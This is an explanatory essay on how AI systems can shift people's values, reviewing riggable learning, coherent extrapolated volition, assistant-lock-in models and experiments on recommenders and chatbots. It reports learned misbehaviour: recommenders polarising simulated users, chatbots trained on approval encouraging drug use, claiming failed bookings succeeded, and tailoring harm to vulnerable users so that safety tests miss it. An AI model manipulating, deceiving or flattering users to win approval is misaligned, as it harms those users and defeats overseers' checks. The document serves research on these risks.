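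In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows the mother's answer but walks over to hear it, because only an answer it has heard counts. The second case is the most troubling for value learning. The learner knows that either parent would say "doctor", but it avoids asking because staying in doubt lets it take the money with a 50% chance of being right. An AI that expected people to give it a demanding answer would have a similar reason not to ask them.

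A riggable learner may also choose an action that lowers its reward under every reward function it might end up with. Suppose the child knows both parents' answers and loses a point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, while asking the father earns 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable learning process can produce such behaviour after a suitable relabelling of its reward functions, and that an unriggable one never does.

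An AI can still gain by changing its goal when the process that sets the goal is unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a switch that reverses its goal but not its side. The chance that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the AI will press the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, an AI could make people want whatever was going to happen to them anyway, without making any particular wish more common overall.

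Armstrong and colleagues also describe how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose somebody tells an AI to maximise the reward function written in an envelope. If the AI has to follow what was in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot change its instructions. If it has to follow whatever is there an hour from now, it can write its own. If it has to follow what would have been there an hour from now if nobody had switched it on, it can still put a note in the envelope, but the note has no bearing on its instructions.

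The AI in the lake town has the second kind of instruction, because it serves whatever values people will have. Designers could instead tie it to the values people held on a certain date, but those people may never have thought about the choices that later technology brings, such as whether to edit their children's genes. Or designers could use the values people would have had without the AI, but somebody would have to estimate what those are.

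The fix has another drawback. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers usually want people to be able to correct an AI while it learns, but this gives the AI a reason to influence the corrections.

### Would an aligned AI refrain?

The main objection to the mutable-values argument is that people already care about how they come to hold their values. Residents of the lake town might love fishing and still be angry to learn that the AI had steered them towards it because anglers are easy to please. Such concerns are second-order values, meaning values about which values to have and how to acquire them. An AI that serves all human values has to serve these too. On this view, a value learner that steers people has failed to learn something important about them.

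The objection works well for lies, threats and secret manipulation, which most people clearly reject. It works less well for the lake and the music school, because second-order values are vague. Few people could say in advance whether an AI's choice between the two is more like manipulation or like the influence of a good teacher. Asking the residents would help, but the AI would still have to decide how to describe the options, and leaving the money unspent would also shape the children.

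Second-order values can also change. People who grow up with an AI that gives good advice may stop minding when it guides their tastes, and their children may think it odd that anyone ever minded. The AI could bring this about while doing only what people accepted at each step. A defender of the objection can reply that people today would also resent having their resistance worn down in this way. That is probably true, and the reply succeeds if the AI must keep respecting today's resentment after people stop feeling it. But then the AI no longer serves whatever people value at the time.

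The disagreement is therefore partly about what "aligned" means. Carroll and colleagues ask whether Alice's assistant counts as aligned when only her later self endorses its influence. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which second-order values don't help settle the question. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then come to dislike the poet's life and wish the assistant had left him alone. If it does leave him alone, his greatest ambition goes unfulfilled.

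If "aligned" means serving people's values as they are at each moment, people's objection to being steered protects them only while they still object. If it means serving the values they held when the AI was switched on, that objection still counts, but so do their mistakes. If it means serving the values they would have after careful reflection, they would be protected from manipulation and could still improve, provided that the result of the reflection does not depend on what the AI does.

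### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which describes a goal for a future superintelligent AI. It starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is, roughly, what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. The AI would act on these wishes only where they agree strongly enough.

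The calculation includes second-order values. In one example, Fred decides to murder Steve and tells himself this will stop Steve from hurting others. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he is acting out of hatred but believes hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

Arbital's later online article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines the goal as what people alive now would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had better self-knowledge and self-control. If there is a definite answer to what they would want, the AI cannot change it by persuading people later, so the goal is close to an uninfluenceable one. The article rejects the simpler idea of predicting what civilisation will think in a thousand years,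 because the AI would affect the result, and in a future without the AI, people might ruin their own judgment by tampering with their brains. The definition therefore needs a criterion for which changes of mind count as improvements.

Critics doubt that anyone could compute such an answer, especially if it depends on how people would mature together. Cultural change is chaotic, so tiny differences can grow until forecasts become useless. A culture that contains powerful AIs is even harder to predict, because a forecaster would have to work out in advance what those AIs will discover and decide. If a program could do that accurately and much faster than the AIs, people would use it instead. At best, the forecaster could produce a range of possible future values, perhaps in several distinct clusters. Somebody would still have to decide how far ahead to look and how to combine the results, and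 those decisions would bring back much of the freedom to choose that the proposal was meant to remove.

Yudkowsky partly anticipated this. He uses "spread" for how unpredictable a volition is, "muddle" for how inconsistent it is, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain to the person's present self. Derek's case is a muddle, and so is the case of someone who would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not. Yudkowsky thinks the AI should leave options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable. If there is too much spread and muddle, he thinks it should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

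He would also give distant future selves more power to forbid than to command. If they would probably value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should stop people from destroying cheesecakes but should not fill their lives with them. Under these rules, chaos mostly reduces how much the AI does. This answers the critics, but it also makes the goal less informative.

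Arbital's version depends less on forecasting culture, because it covers facts, arguments and self-knowledge but not people maturing together. The order and wording of the arguments might still matter. Arbital discusses someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One way to help is to work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular, but Arbital acknowledges that the answer might vary wildly with how this was explained to them. If moral questions are like that, whoever chooses the explanations partly determines the answer. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that the programmers' starting definition of volition might affect the final one.

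He also names a difficulty caused by mutable values. The AI is supposed to predict whether people will regret what it does, but its actions will be one of the main influences on those people. The calculation therefore has to take its own result as an input, and in 2004 he was still looking for a way to prevent an infinite recursion. He intended the proposal only as a starting point that humanity's extrapolated wishes could rewrite or replace. Arbital describes the goal as too complicated for the first AI of this power and recommends starting with one that carries out limited tasks.

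## The view that faithful assistants hold people's values in place

Yudkowsky's proposal bases an AI's goals on what people would want after reflection. A personal assistant with a memory usually has only a record of what its user has wanted so far. An assistant that follows this record faithfully may have no reason to steer its user, but it can still affect how their values develop. People's values would keep changing if the AI did nothing, so an AI that slows this change also influences them when measured against the inaction baseline.

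Suppose the dinner user reads about factory farming and begins to care about animals. The assistant remembers that the user has eaten burgers for three years, so it keeps suggesting them, picks recipes to match and drafts a cheerful reply to a friend's barbecue invitation. The user may still give up meat, but later than they would have without the assistant.

### A model of people and assistants changing together

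Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, of Google DeepMind, model this worry mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They simulate 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. A list of 60 numbers, $V$, represents a person's values, and a second list, $M$, is the assistant's estimate of them. A third list, $E$, represents the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. $E$ drifts because conditions change, for instance as a population ages or an economy moves from farming to industry.

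At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the person's current values:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ says how large that part is. The person's values change as well, for four reasons:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + a(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t) + s(\bar{V}_t - V_t) + \text{noise}$$

The assistant pulls the person towards its estimate with strength $a$. The person adapts to conditions through their own experience at rate $w$, and moves towards the average values of their neighbours in a social network, $\bar{V}_t$, at rate $s$. The noise represents a little random exploration. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero call $a$ "alignment strength", though they concede in a footnote that this usage may not be standard. "Pull" is a better name, because $a$ measures how far talking to the assistant draws a person back towards its estimate of them,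 and an AI could act exactly as its user wishes and still have very little pull.

If everyone faces the same conditions, neighbours have no effect on how fast the average person adapts, because their influence on each other moves them by equal amounts in opposite directions. The lag can therefore be worked out by considering one person and one assistant.

Let conditions drift at a constant speed $v$, and wait until the person and the assistant are both moving at that speed too. The assistant's estimate closes a fraction $\lambda$ of its distance from the person at each step, so to move by $v$ it has to trail the person by $v/\lambda$. The person moves forward by $w$ times their own lag, $L$, and the assistant pulls them back by $a$ times $v/\lambda$. So $wL - av/\lambda = v$, which gives

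$$L = \frac{a+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

The paper's default settings are $\lambda = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$ and a drift of 0.002 per step. In the simulations the drift changes direction at random, but taking it as constant gives these figures:

| Pull $a$ | Person's lag behind conditions | Gap between person and assistant | Steps to halve the remaining lag after a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
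| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 89 |

In this model, the person could notice a problem only from the gap in the third column, which is the same in every row. The assistant always seems to understand its user equally well, because when the user falls behind, the assistant's estimate falls behind by the same amount.

The formula can also be written as $L = (1 + a/\lambda)\,v/w$. Without an assistant the lag would be $v/w$, so the assistant multiplies it by $1 + a/\lambda$. An assistant that learns fast enough does almost no harm, however strong its pull, and one that tracked its user's values perfectly would not pull at all. The danger comes from an out-of-date estimate of those values. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the assistant is in effect acting on the values its user held ten steps ago.

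### The trust trap

In the model, a person uses the assistant with probability

$$P = e^{-\gamma \lVert V - M \rVert^2}$$

where $\gamma$ is 5 by default. With a gap of 0.02, people use the assistant 99.8% of the time, at any strength of pull. $P$ depends on how well the assistant matches the person and ignores how well either of them matches the world. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero call the result a trust trap, in which people keep relying on an assistant that agrees with them while both fall out of step with their circumstances.

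They tested this by changing conditions suddenly. Utility falls as people's values and the assistant's estimate move away from $E$. After $E$ jumped by 0.8, people with a stronger pull took longer to regain 90% of their earlier utility. In a harsher test, $E$ jumped by 1.5 at step 30 of a 150-step run. People with a pull of 0.1 did badly at first but recovered quickly, while people with a pull of 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

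The equations show why. With the default rates and no neighbours or noise, a person with the weak pull moves up to about 0.26 ahead of the assistant after the jump, and usage falls to around 70%. A person with the strong pull never gets more than about 0.11 away, so usage stays above 93%. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whatever they say, makes the trap worse by hiding the gap. The model represents it by multiplying the exponent by $1 - c$, where $c$ runs from 0 towards 1. If $c$ is 0.9, usage in the weak-pull case hardly falls below 97%.

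"Trapped" slightly overstates this, though. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero prove that the effects of any single shock die away in their model, however strong the pull. Going by the halving time in the table, a run that ends 120 steps after the jump ends before the strongly pulled people have caught up. This is a delay that could become permanent if conditions kept moving, rather than lock-in in the strict sense, where values stop changing.

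Institutions can lengthen the delay. Suppose $E$ depends partly on what people already value, because laws and customs follow public opinion at some rate $k$. If $v_0$ is the speed at which conditions would drift on their own, the whole society settles into moving at

$$v = \frac{v_0}{1 + \frac{k}{w}\left(1 + \frac{a}{\lambda}\right)}$$

With $k$ equal to $w$ and the default learning rate, the speed is half the original with no pull, a third with a pull of 0.1 and a seventh with a pull of 0.5. The paper calls this "double stagnation".

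### Does any pull do harm?

The paper's main theorem is that, under steady drift, a stronger fixed pull always increases total error. Total error combines the squared lags of the person and the assistant, weighted by how often the person relies on each. A stronger pull lengthens both lags and leaves usage unchanged, since the gap doesn't depend on $a$. The best fixed pull is therefore as close to zero as possible. With the default settings, the pair gets about 99% of the maximum utility with no pull and about 87% with a pull of 0.5.

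The theorem is sound, but its result depends mostly on the assumptions. When the person delegates a task, the assistant acts on its estimate, which under steady drift is always further behind than the person is. Delegating therefore never helps anyone in the model, so the pull has no benefit to weigh against its harm. The pull also doesn't depend on how much the person uses the assistant. The paper's general formula allows for such a link, but the version that Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero simulate leaves it out, so a user who gave up the assistant would feel the same pull as before.

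The assumption about $E$ is harder to accept. In the model, conditions determine a best set of values, and any distance from it counts as a loss. If public opinion turned against the rights of a minority, $E$ might move with it, and an assistant that kept its users attached to their old tolerance would score badly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero list this as a limitation, and accept that holding on to past preferences may protect people against some catastrophic changes. By his original values, Bob would have been better off with an assistant that held him back.

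The proposed remedy has the same problem. The pull weakens whenever the person is far from $E$, the values that the times call for, and recovers once the person has caught up. In simulation, this frees people quickly after a shock, provided the assistant also learns faster in the meantime. But the assistant needs to know $E$ to do this, and an AI that knew $E$, or thought it did, would be deciding which values people ought to move towards. The paper says only that developers would have to approximate the signal with some proxy.

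One argument for caring about the delay doesn't rely on $E$. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who holds that some experiences change people in ways they cannot foresee, so an assistant that holds someone to their present values may keep them from those experiences. They also cite Richard Pettigrew, who thinks a person whose values change should choose by weighing the values of their past, present and expected future selves. An assistant that learns only from the record gives the future selves no weight. I think this argument is a better reason to worry than the theorem, because it applies even when nobody can tell whether a change would be an improvement.

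### Which way do assistants pull?

In the basic model, an assistant can only pull its user backwards. It cannot show them an unfamiliar argument or bring a new concern to their attention. The paper's appendix relaxes this restriction a little, but mostly in ways that make the problem worse. If the assistant also filters what its user learns about the world, so that half of what the user takes for current conditions is the assistant's old estimate, the lag at a pull of 0.1 rises from 0.08 to 0.18.

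Developers also train assistants towards values that the developers choose, which the appendix represents as a fixed point that attracts every assistant's estimate. In an example with two groups, the groups' best values are +1 and −1 and the developers' values are at 0. If an assistant's estimate moves towards the developers' values as fast as it moves towards the user's, then with a pull of 0.1 and the default rate of adaptation, each group settles halfway between the developers' values and its own best values. The assistants here draw people towards the developers' values rather than holding them to their own past values.

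There is some evidence that remembered history affects what assistants do. *MemBubble* (2026) tests how an assistant's memory reduces the variety of its answers to open-ended requests. It uses fixed histories, so it can't show whether users follow the narrower suggestions, or whether the narrowing grows as the memory does. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets the picture of a user it has built up override the user's current request without permission. It contrasts this with sycophancy, which gives too much weight to what the user says now. The two faults could have opposite effects on the dinner user, since a sycophantic assistant would praise the new vegetarianism and one with schema lock-in would order the burger. The equations treat sycophancy only as a way of hiding the gap, and leave out the possibility that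 flattery speeds up a change.

None of the numbers in the model come from data on people. Nobody has measured $a$, $\lambda$ or $w$ for any user, and a step doesn't correspond to a day or a year. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero present the model as a way to choose, using little compute, which richer simulations to run, and say that simulations cannot replace studies of real use.

### The lock-in hypothesis

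Another line of work does use data from real people. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider one language model that serves everybody. Developers train it on what people write and prefer, it repeats those views authoritatively, and developers train the next version on what people write and prefer after hearing them. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this loop will eventually leave a population confident in false beliefs. They use "lock-in" for any belief or value that becomes dominant and hard to dislodge, so the term covers more than an AI returning people to what they valued before.

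Their mathematical model has $n$ people and one AI, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes a fresh, noisy measurement at every step and also hears the AI's estimate, and the AI hears everybody's. The mistake is double counting. When somebody tells the AI what they think, and the AI passes back an average that includes their own view, they take it for independent confirmation. Let $\tau_1$ be the AI's trust in each person and $\tau_2$ each person's trust in the AI, where a trust of 0.1 means counting the other's stated confidence at a tenth of its value. The group is certain to miss the truth if

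$$n\,\tau_1\tau_2 > 1$$

and certain to reach it otherwise. Each round trip through the AI multiplies borrowed confidence by the quantity on the left. Above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while the confidence that people earn from their own measurements grows only in a straight line, so the errors of the first few rounds drown out everything learned later.

With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 on both sides is enough to meet the theorem's condition. Qiu and colleagues call this condition weak, but say it may not hold for very large groups, because people trust each source less as the group grows. Nobody has measured either kind of trust. Oddly, the people in the model also never ask why their own measurements keep disagreeing with what the AI tells them. The theorem concerns beliefs, since the unknown number is a fact. With values there may be no truth to miss, so only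 the unearned confidence would carry over.

Qiu and colleagues studied a case closer to values by simulating 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. They gave each simulated person an opinion from an online debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, another copy of the model, posing as an expert, read all the opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people then revised their views according to how much they had been told to trust the expert. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. On the topic reported in most detail, opinions started in two camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, and after 200 rounds almost everyone was near 0.9.

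This is a different danger from the one in the dinner example. Most of the simulated people gave up their old views quite quickly, and only then stopped changing. They were also language models instructed to defer, with no new evidence to consider. Groups that include people may behave differently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reviews work in which people and AI systems together amplified small biases in judgment. But it also cites a story-rewriting experiment in which mixed groups kept a better balance than groups of AI systems, which lost variety, and preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in mixed networks.

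### Reading the WildChat data

The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for their data. Qiu and colleagues took about 838,000 conversations from 167,062 users over a year, then removed 97,809 that looked automated. They arranged the concepts they extracted in a tree $\mathcal{T}$, with specific concepts at the ends of the branches and broad clusters near the root. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

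Their main measure takes pairs of concepts $u$ and $v$ at random from a set of conversations $\mathcal{C}$ and finds the smallest branch that contains both, $\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}$. The bigger that branch usually is, the more varied the conversations:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}_{u,v \sim \mathcal{C}}\left[\,|\mathcal{T}| / |\mathcal{T}_{l(u,v)}|\,\right]}{\log |\mathcal{T}|}$$

$D$ is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are all the same. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean that the conversations stay within a branch of about a thousand.

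Qiu and colleagues found that the variety of value-laden concepts fell significantly over time for users of GPT-4 and rose significantly for users of GPT-3.5-turbo. They then looked for a kink, a sudden change of slope, on the dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a kink on one of those dates suggests that the switch caused it. By the main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches they could test. Other measures mostly gave the same result for two of the switches and were unclear for the third. They also followed the most active 1% of users individually. All six versions of this analysis gave a negative effect, but only two were significant, and the version using the main measure was not ($p = 0.07$).

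Even a clear kink would leave it uncertain whether the feedback loop was the cause. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, including style, abilities and the subjects it refuses to discuss, and any of these could change what people ask about. The hypothesis requires the drop to come from training on people's earlier views, but Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occur.

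The mix of users may also have changed. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. The user base as a whole changed a good deal, but individuals hardly changed, and the trend came from new users with different habits. The paper also compared Copilot with WildChat and found that WildChat, which Qiu and colleagues had described as free of self-selection bias, draws heavily on unusually proficient users. Qiu and colleagues analysed individual users to account for changes in the mix, but that analysis covers only the heaviest users, and WildChat identifies users only by a hashed IP address, which several people may share.

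Hicke and Tomlinson did find that Copilot users narrowed their range of tasks and subjects by roughly 10 to 30%, though less active WildChat users widened theirs. The narrowing looks more like people learning what a tool is good for than a change in what they care about. Variety of concepts is also a doubtful measure of values. It counts two users who ask about abortion from opposite sides as alike, and a user who stops asking about religion may be as devout as ever.

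Qiu and colleagues want randomised trials, and suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users and not others. This could show how the replies affect people, but the companies that train chatbots control the other half of the loop, in which new versions learn from people whom earlier versions have influenced.

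## What experiments show about AI systems changing people

Companies control the training of the chatbots people use, but researchers can build small training loops in which programs play the users. These simulations test whether a chatbot learns to influence users when that increases its reward. They can't show how much real people would change, because the researcher decides how the simulated users react. Other experiments measure the effect on real people, usually by having a chatbot try to persuade them and then asking what they think.

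### Programs that found influence without looking ahead

A learner may benefit from changing people and still never learn to do it, because its training never connects the change with the benefit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls such an incentive hidden and presents tests of which training methods reveal it to the learner. The tests are so simple that a learner that could detect the incentive would almost certainly follow it.

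In one test, a program guesses two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. Guessing high therefore increases the program's error now but makes its task easier later.

In the other test, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player either cooperates or defects, against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point on the current move but loses a full point on the next. A program that always defects averages −½ per move, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the programs to maximise only their score on the current move, so a program working as intended would defect.

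Programs with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Many failed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best 20%. A copy that has made its own task easier scores better, so it is kept and duplicated, even though none of the copies plans ahead. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

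Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, could fail without any such selection. In three of five runs, it cooperated on 80–90% of moves even though it was set to ignore the future. A program that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, so it learns to associate cooperation with good scores.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site and scored its recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. Putting a topic at the top of the page increased interest in it among the kind of reader who saw it, and readers who disliked the top article visited less often. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted of a single kind of reader. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and the readers' interests and the make-up of the audience changed faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those with population-based training caused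 more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below.

This experiment comes close to directly testing the claim that pursuing accuracy makes people more predictable, and it supports a narrower version. Krueger and colleagues built the change in readers into the simulation, so they found only that selecting among versions of the recommender increased it. Some of the change also came from readers leaving rather than changing their minds. Still, the result strengthens Ammann's point that a company can steer people with short-sighted recommenders, because population-based training resembles the tests companies use to choose between versions.

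Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any influence it has had on the environment. This removed most failures in the two simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

### Recommenders that plan ahead

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a recommender to get as many clicks as possible while showing a simulated user 30 political articles, each left-wing, centrist or right-wing. One simulated user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of centrist and right-wing ones. Showing this user a right-wing article made them more likely to click on left-wing articles later, up to a ceiling of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this reaction on research suggesting that exposure to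 opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. It used roughly the first quarter of the articles to find out which side the user was on. During the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked. After that, it showed articles from the user's own side.

Thirty left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks from the user just described. If 16 right-wing articles were enough to bring the user to the ceiling, they would earn 1.6 clicks and the remaining 14 left-wing articles would earn 10.5, for a total of 12.1. So polarising this user earns more clicks if it takes 16 right-wing articles or fewer.

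The recommender did not polarise the centrist user, whose preferences its articles could not shift, but it did use the three-phase strategy on new users who were not in its training. The strategy brought little benefit, since a crude rule that recommended at random for ten articles and then stuck with the most-clicked source did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the manipulative strategy even though a gentler one was nearly as good. At least in this simulation, a company could have given up the manipulation without losing much.

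Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, and what changes in their simulation is the probability of a click. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, modelled preferences more explicitly, as a direction on a circle. Their simulated users began near 130 degrees and drifted towards preferences that the recommendations made convenient. Near 80 and 270 degrees, the users chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised engagement over the whole interaction. They also trained a version of the long-term recommender with a penalty for moving users away from where they started or would otherwise have gone. They then valued each one's recommendations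 in three ways:

| How the recommendations scored | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' preferences at each moment | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By users' initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. Bob's case follows the same pattern, except that here a program arrived at it by trial and error. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty kept users closer to their initial preferences and reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%.

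The experiment also tested whether a company could predict such a drift before releasing a recommender. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of simulated users' past choices and used it to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated the difference between them. On the sum of the three scores, the penalised recommender beat the unpenalised one by nearly 10 points, but the model predicted a lead of about 6.

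Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will be like this. The simulation can't show whether real people become easier to engage as they become more predictable, because the researchers built that into their simulated users.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a similar test on chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and had other language models play its users and rate its replies with a thumbs up or down. They trained the chatbot on the ratings, collected new conversations with the result, and repeated the cycle. The conversations covered four situations:

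- A user tells a therapy chatbot that they want to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and likes replies that support them.
- A user asks for a flight or other booking, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asks for advice. If they try it, they enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.
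- A user asks a political question in a way that reveals their own opinion.

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour in all four situations within a few rounds of training. It encouraged people to take drugs, said that failed bookings had succeeded, and agreed with extreme political views. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the risks, and many more of them did it.

These behaviours differ in whether they change the user. The therapy and political chatbots won approval by telling people what they already wanted to hear, and the booking chatbot won it mostly by deceiving them about a fact. Only the chatbot that advised undecided users clearly got better ratings by first changing the user. It changed a choice and some beliefs about risk, but there was no sign that it changed what the user cared about. Williams and colleagues concede that this scenario with undecided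 users is unrealistic.

The researchers also tested a less extreme version of the therapy case, in which only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful support and the chatbot had a description of each user's character. It learned to encourage drug use among those 2% and give everyone else sound advice. This earned higher ratings because giving everyone sound advice would please only 98 of every 100 users, while tailoring the response to each user could please all 100.

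Targeting makes the problem hard to detect. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the resulting chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but in the booking case the chatbot stopped lying and instead tried more subtly to talk users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

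Larger models from another family, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. Training over as many as ten steps produced no clear increase in harm compared with training over one or two, although the theorem that Carroll and colleagues proved in 2024 implies that, with a long enough horizon, a system can get more reward by changing someone. Williams and colleagues attribute their result to their training method, which was unstable over longer conversations, so the experiment does not test the theorem.

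The researchers did not train on real users because doing so would have been expensive and possibly unethical. As partial support, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) with real evaluators. It found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince people that its wrong answers to factual and programming questions are right, which is an effect on beliefs about particular answers.

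### From simulations to products

No later experiment seems to have repeated the training of Williams and colleagues with real users, but work from 2025 and 2026 bears on parts of it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes that designers should deliberately influence the people who give feedback. Training on human feedback works better when people give it in the way the designers' model assumes, so the researchers designed interfaces and training sessions to get people to do so. At least one of the three methods they tested brought people closer to the assumed model, though its effect was significant only in some settings. The people may simply have learned how to answer the questions, which is far from a change in values, but the designers did improve the fit by changing the people as well as the model.

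*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders using a model that predicts how a user will respond to an item, and bases their reward on that prediction. The model's predictions depend on the user's history, so changing old five-star ratings to one star changes later ones. In one test, the model simulated a user over ten turns of recommendations. The researchers attribute 48% of the model's errors to user choices that were inherently random or depended on circumstances it could not observe. Long-horizon training against simulated users is therefore becoming more practical, but a recommender can only learn the kinds of influence that the user model includes.

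Some developers already train AI systems on signs of approval or continued use. Irvine and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise replies that kept users of Chai's commercial chatbot engaged, and used it to reject the others. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and more users came back. This is good evidence that selecting for engagement changes what real people do, but the researchers measured only how much people used the chatbot, not whether their values or beliefs changed.

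The best-documented case of approval-seeking going wrong in a widely used AI product is an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

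The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The case resembles the simulations in that the people who might have been harmed were also the ones whose approval counted in the update's favour. It is weaker evidence about cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that separated their effects. OpenAI also did not report measuring whether users' opinions or values had changed, and three days is probably too short for a lasting change in values.

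Later that year, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, though it did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. That describes how the company evaluates its product. Whether return visits also affect training is a separate question, which matters because they are a long-horizon measure. Outsiders can't tell from such statements what time horizon a chatbot is trained on.

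### What happens to opinions and beliefs

An opinion is about something specific, such as a law or a politician, while a value applies across many situations. People can change an opinion without changing any value. A parent who cares about children's health may oppose a ban on phones in schools, read a study of how phones affect sleep, and then support the ban. A survey about the ban would record a change in the parent's opinion, although the parent's values stayed the same.

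*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites three experiments, all measuring opinions or beliefs, as evidence that AI can influence its users. In the first, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language model that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports that research on biased writing assistants has also found that most people don't notice the influence and that warnings don't prevent it. An interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions presented as fixed text.

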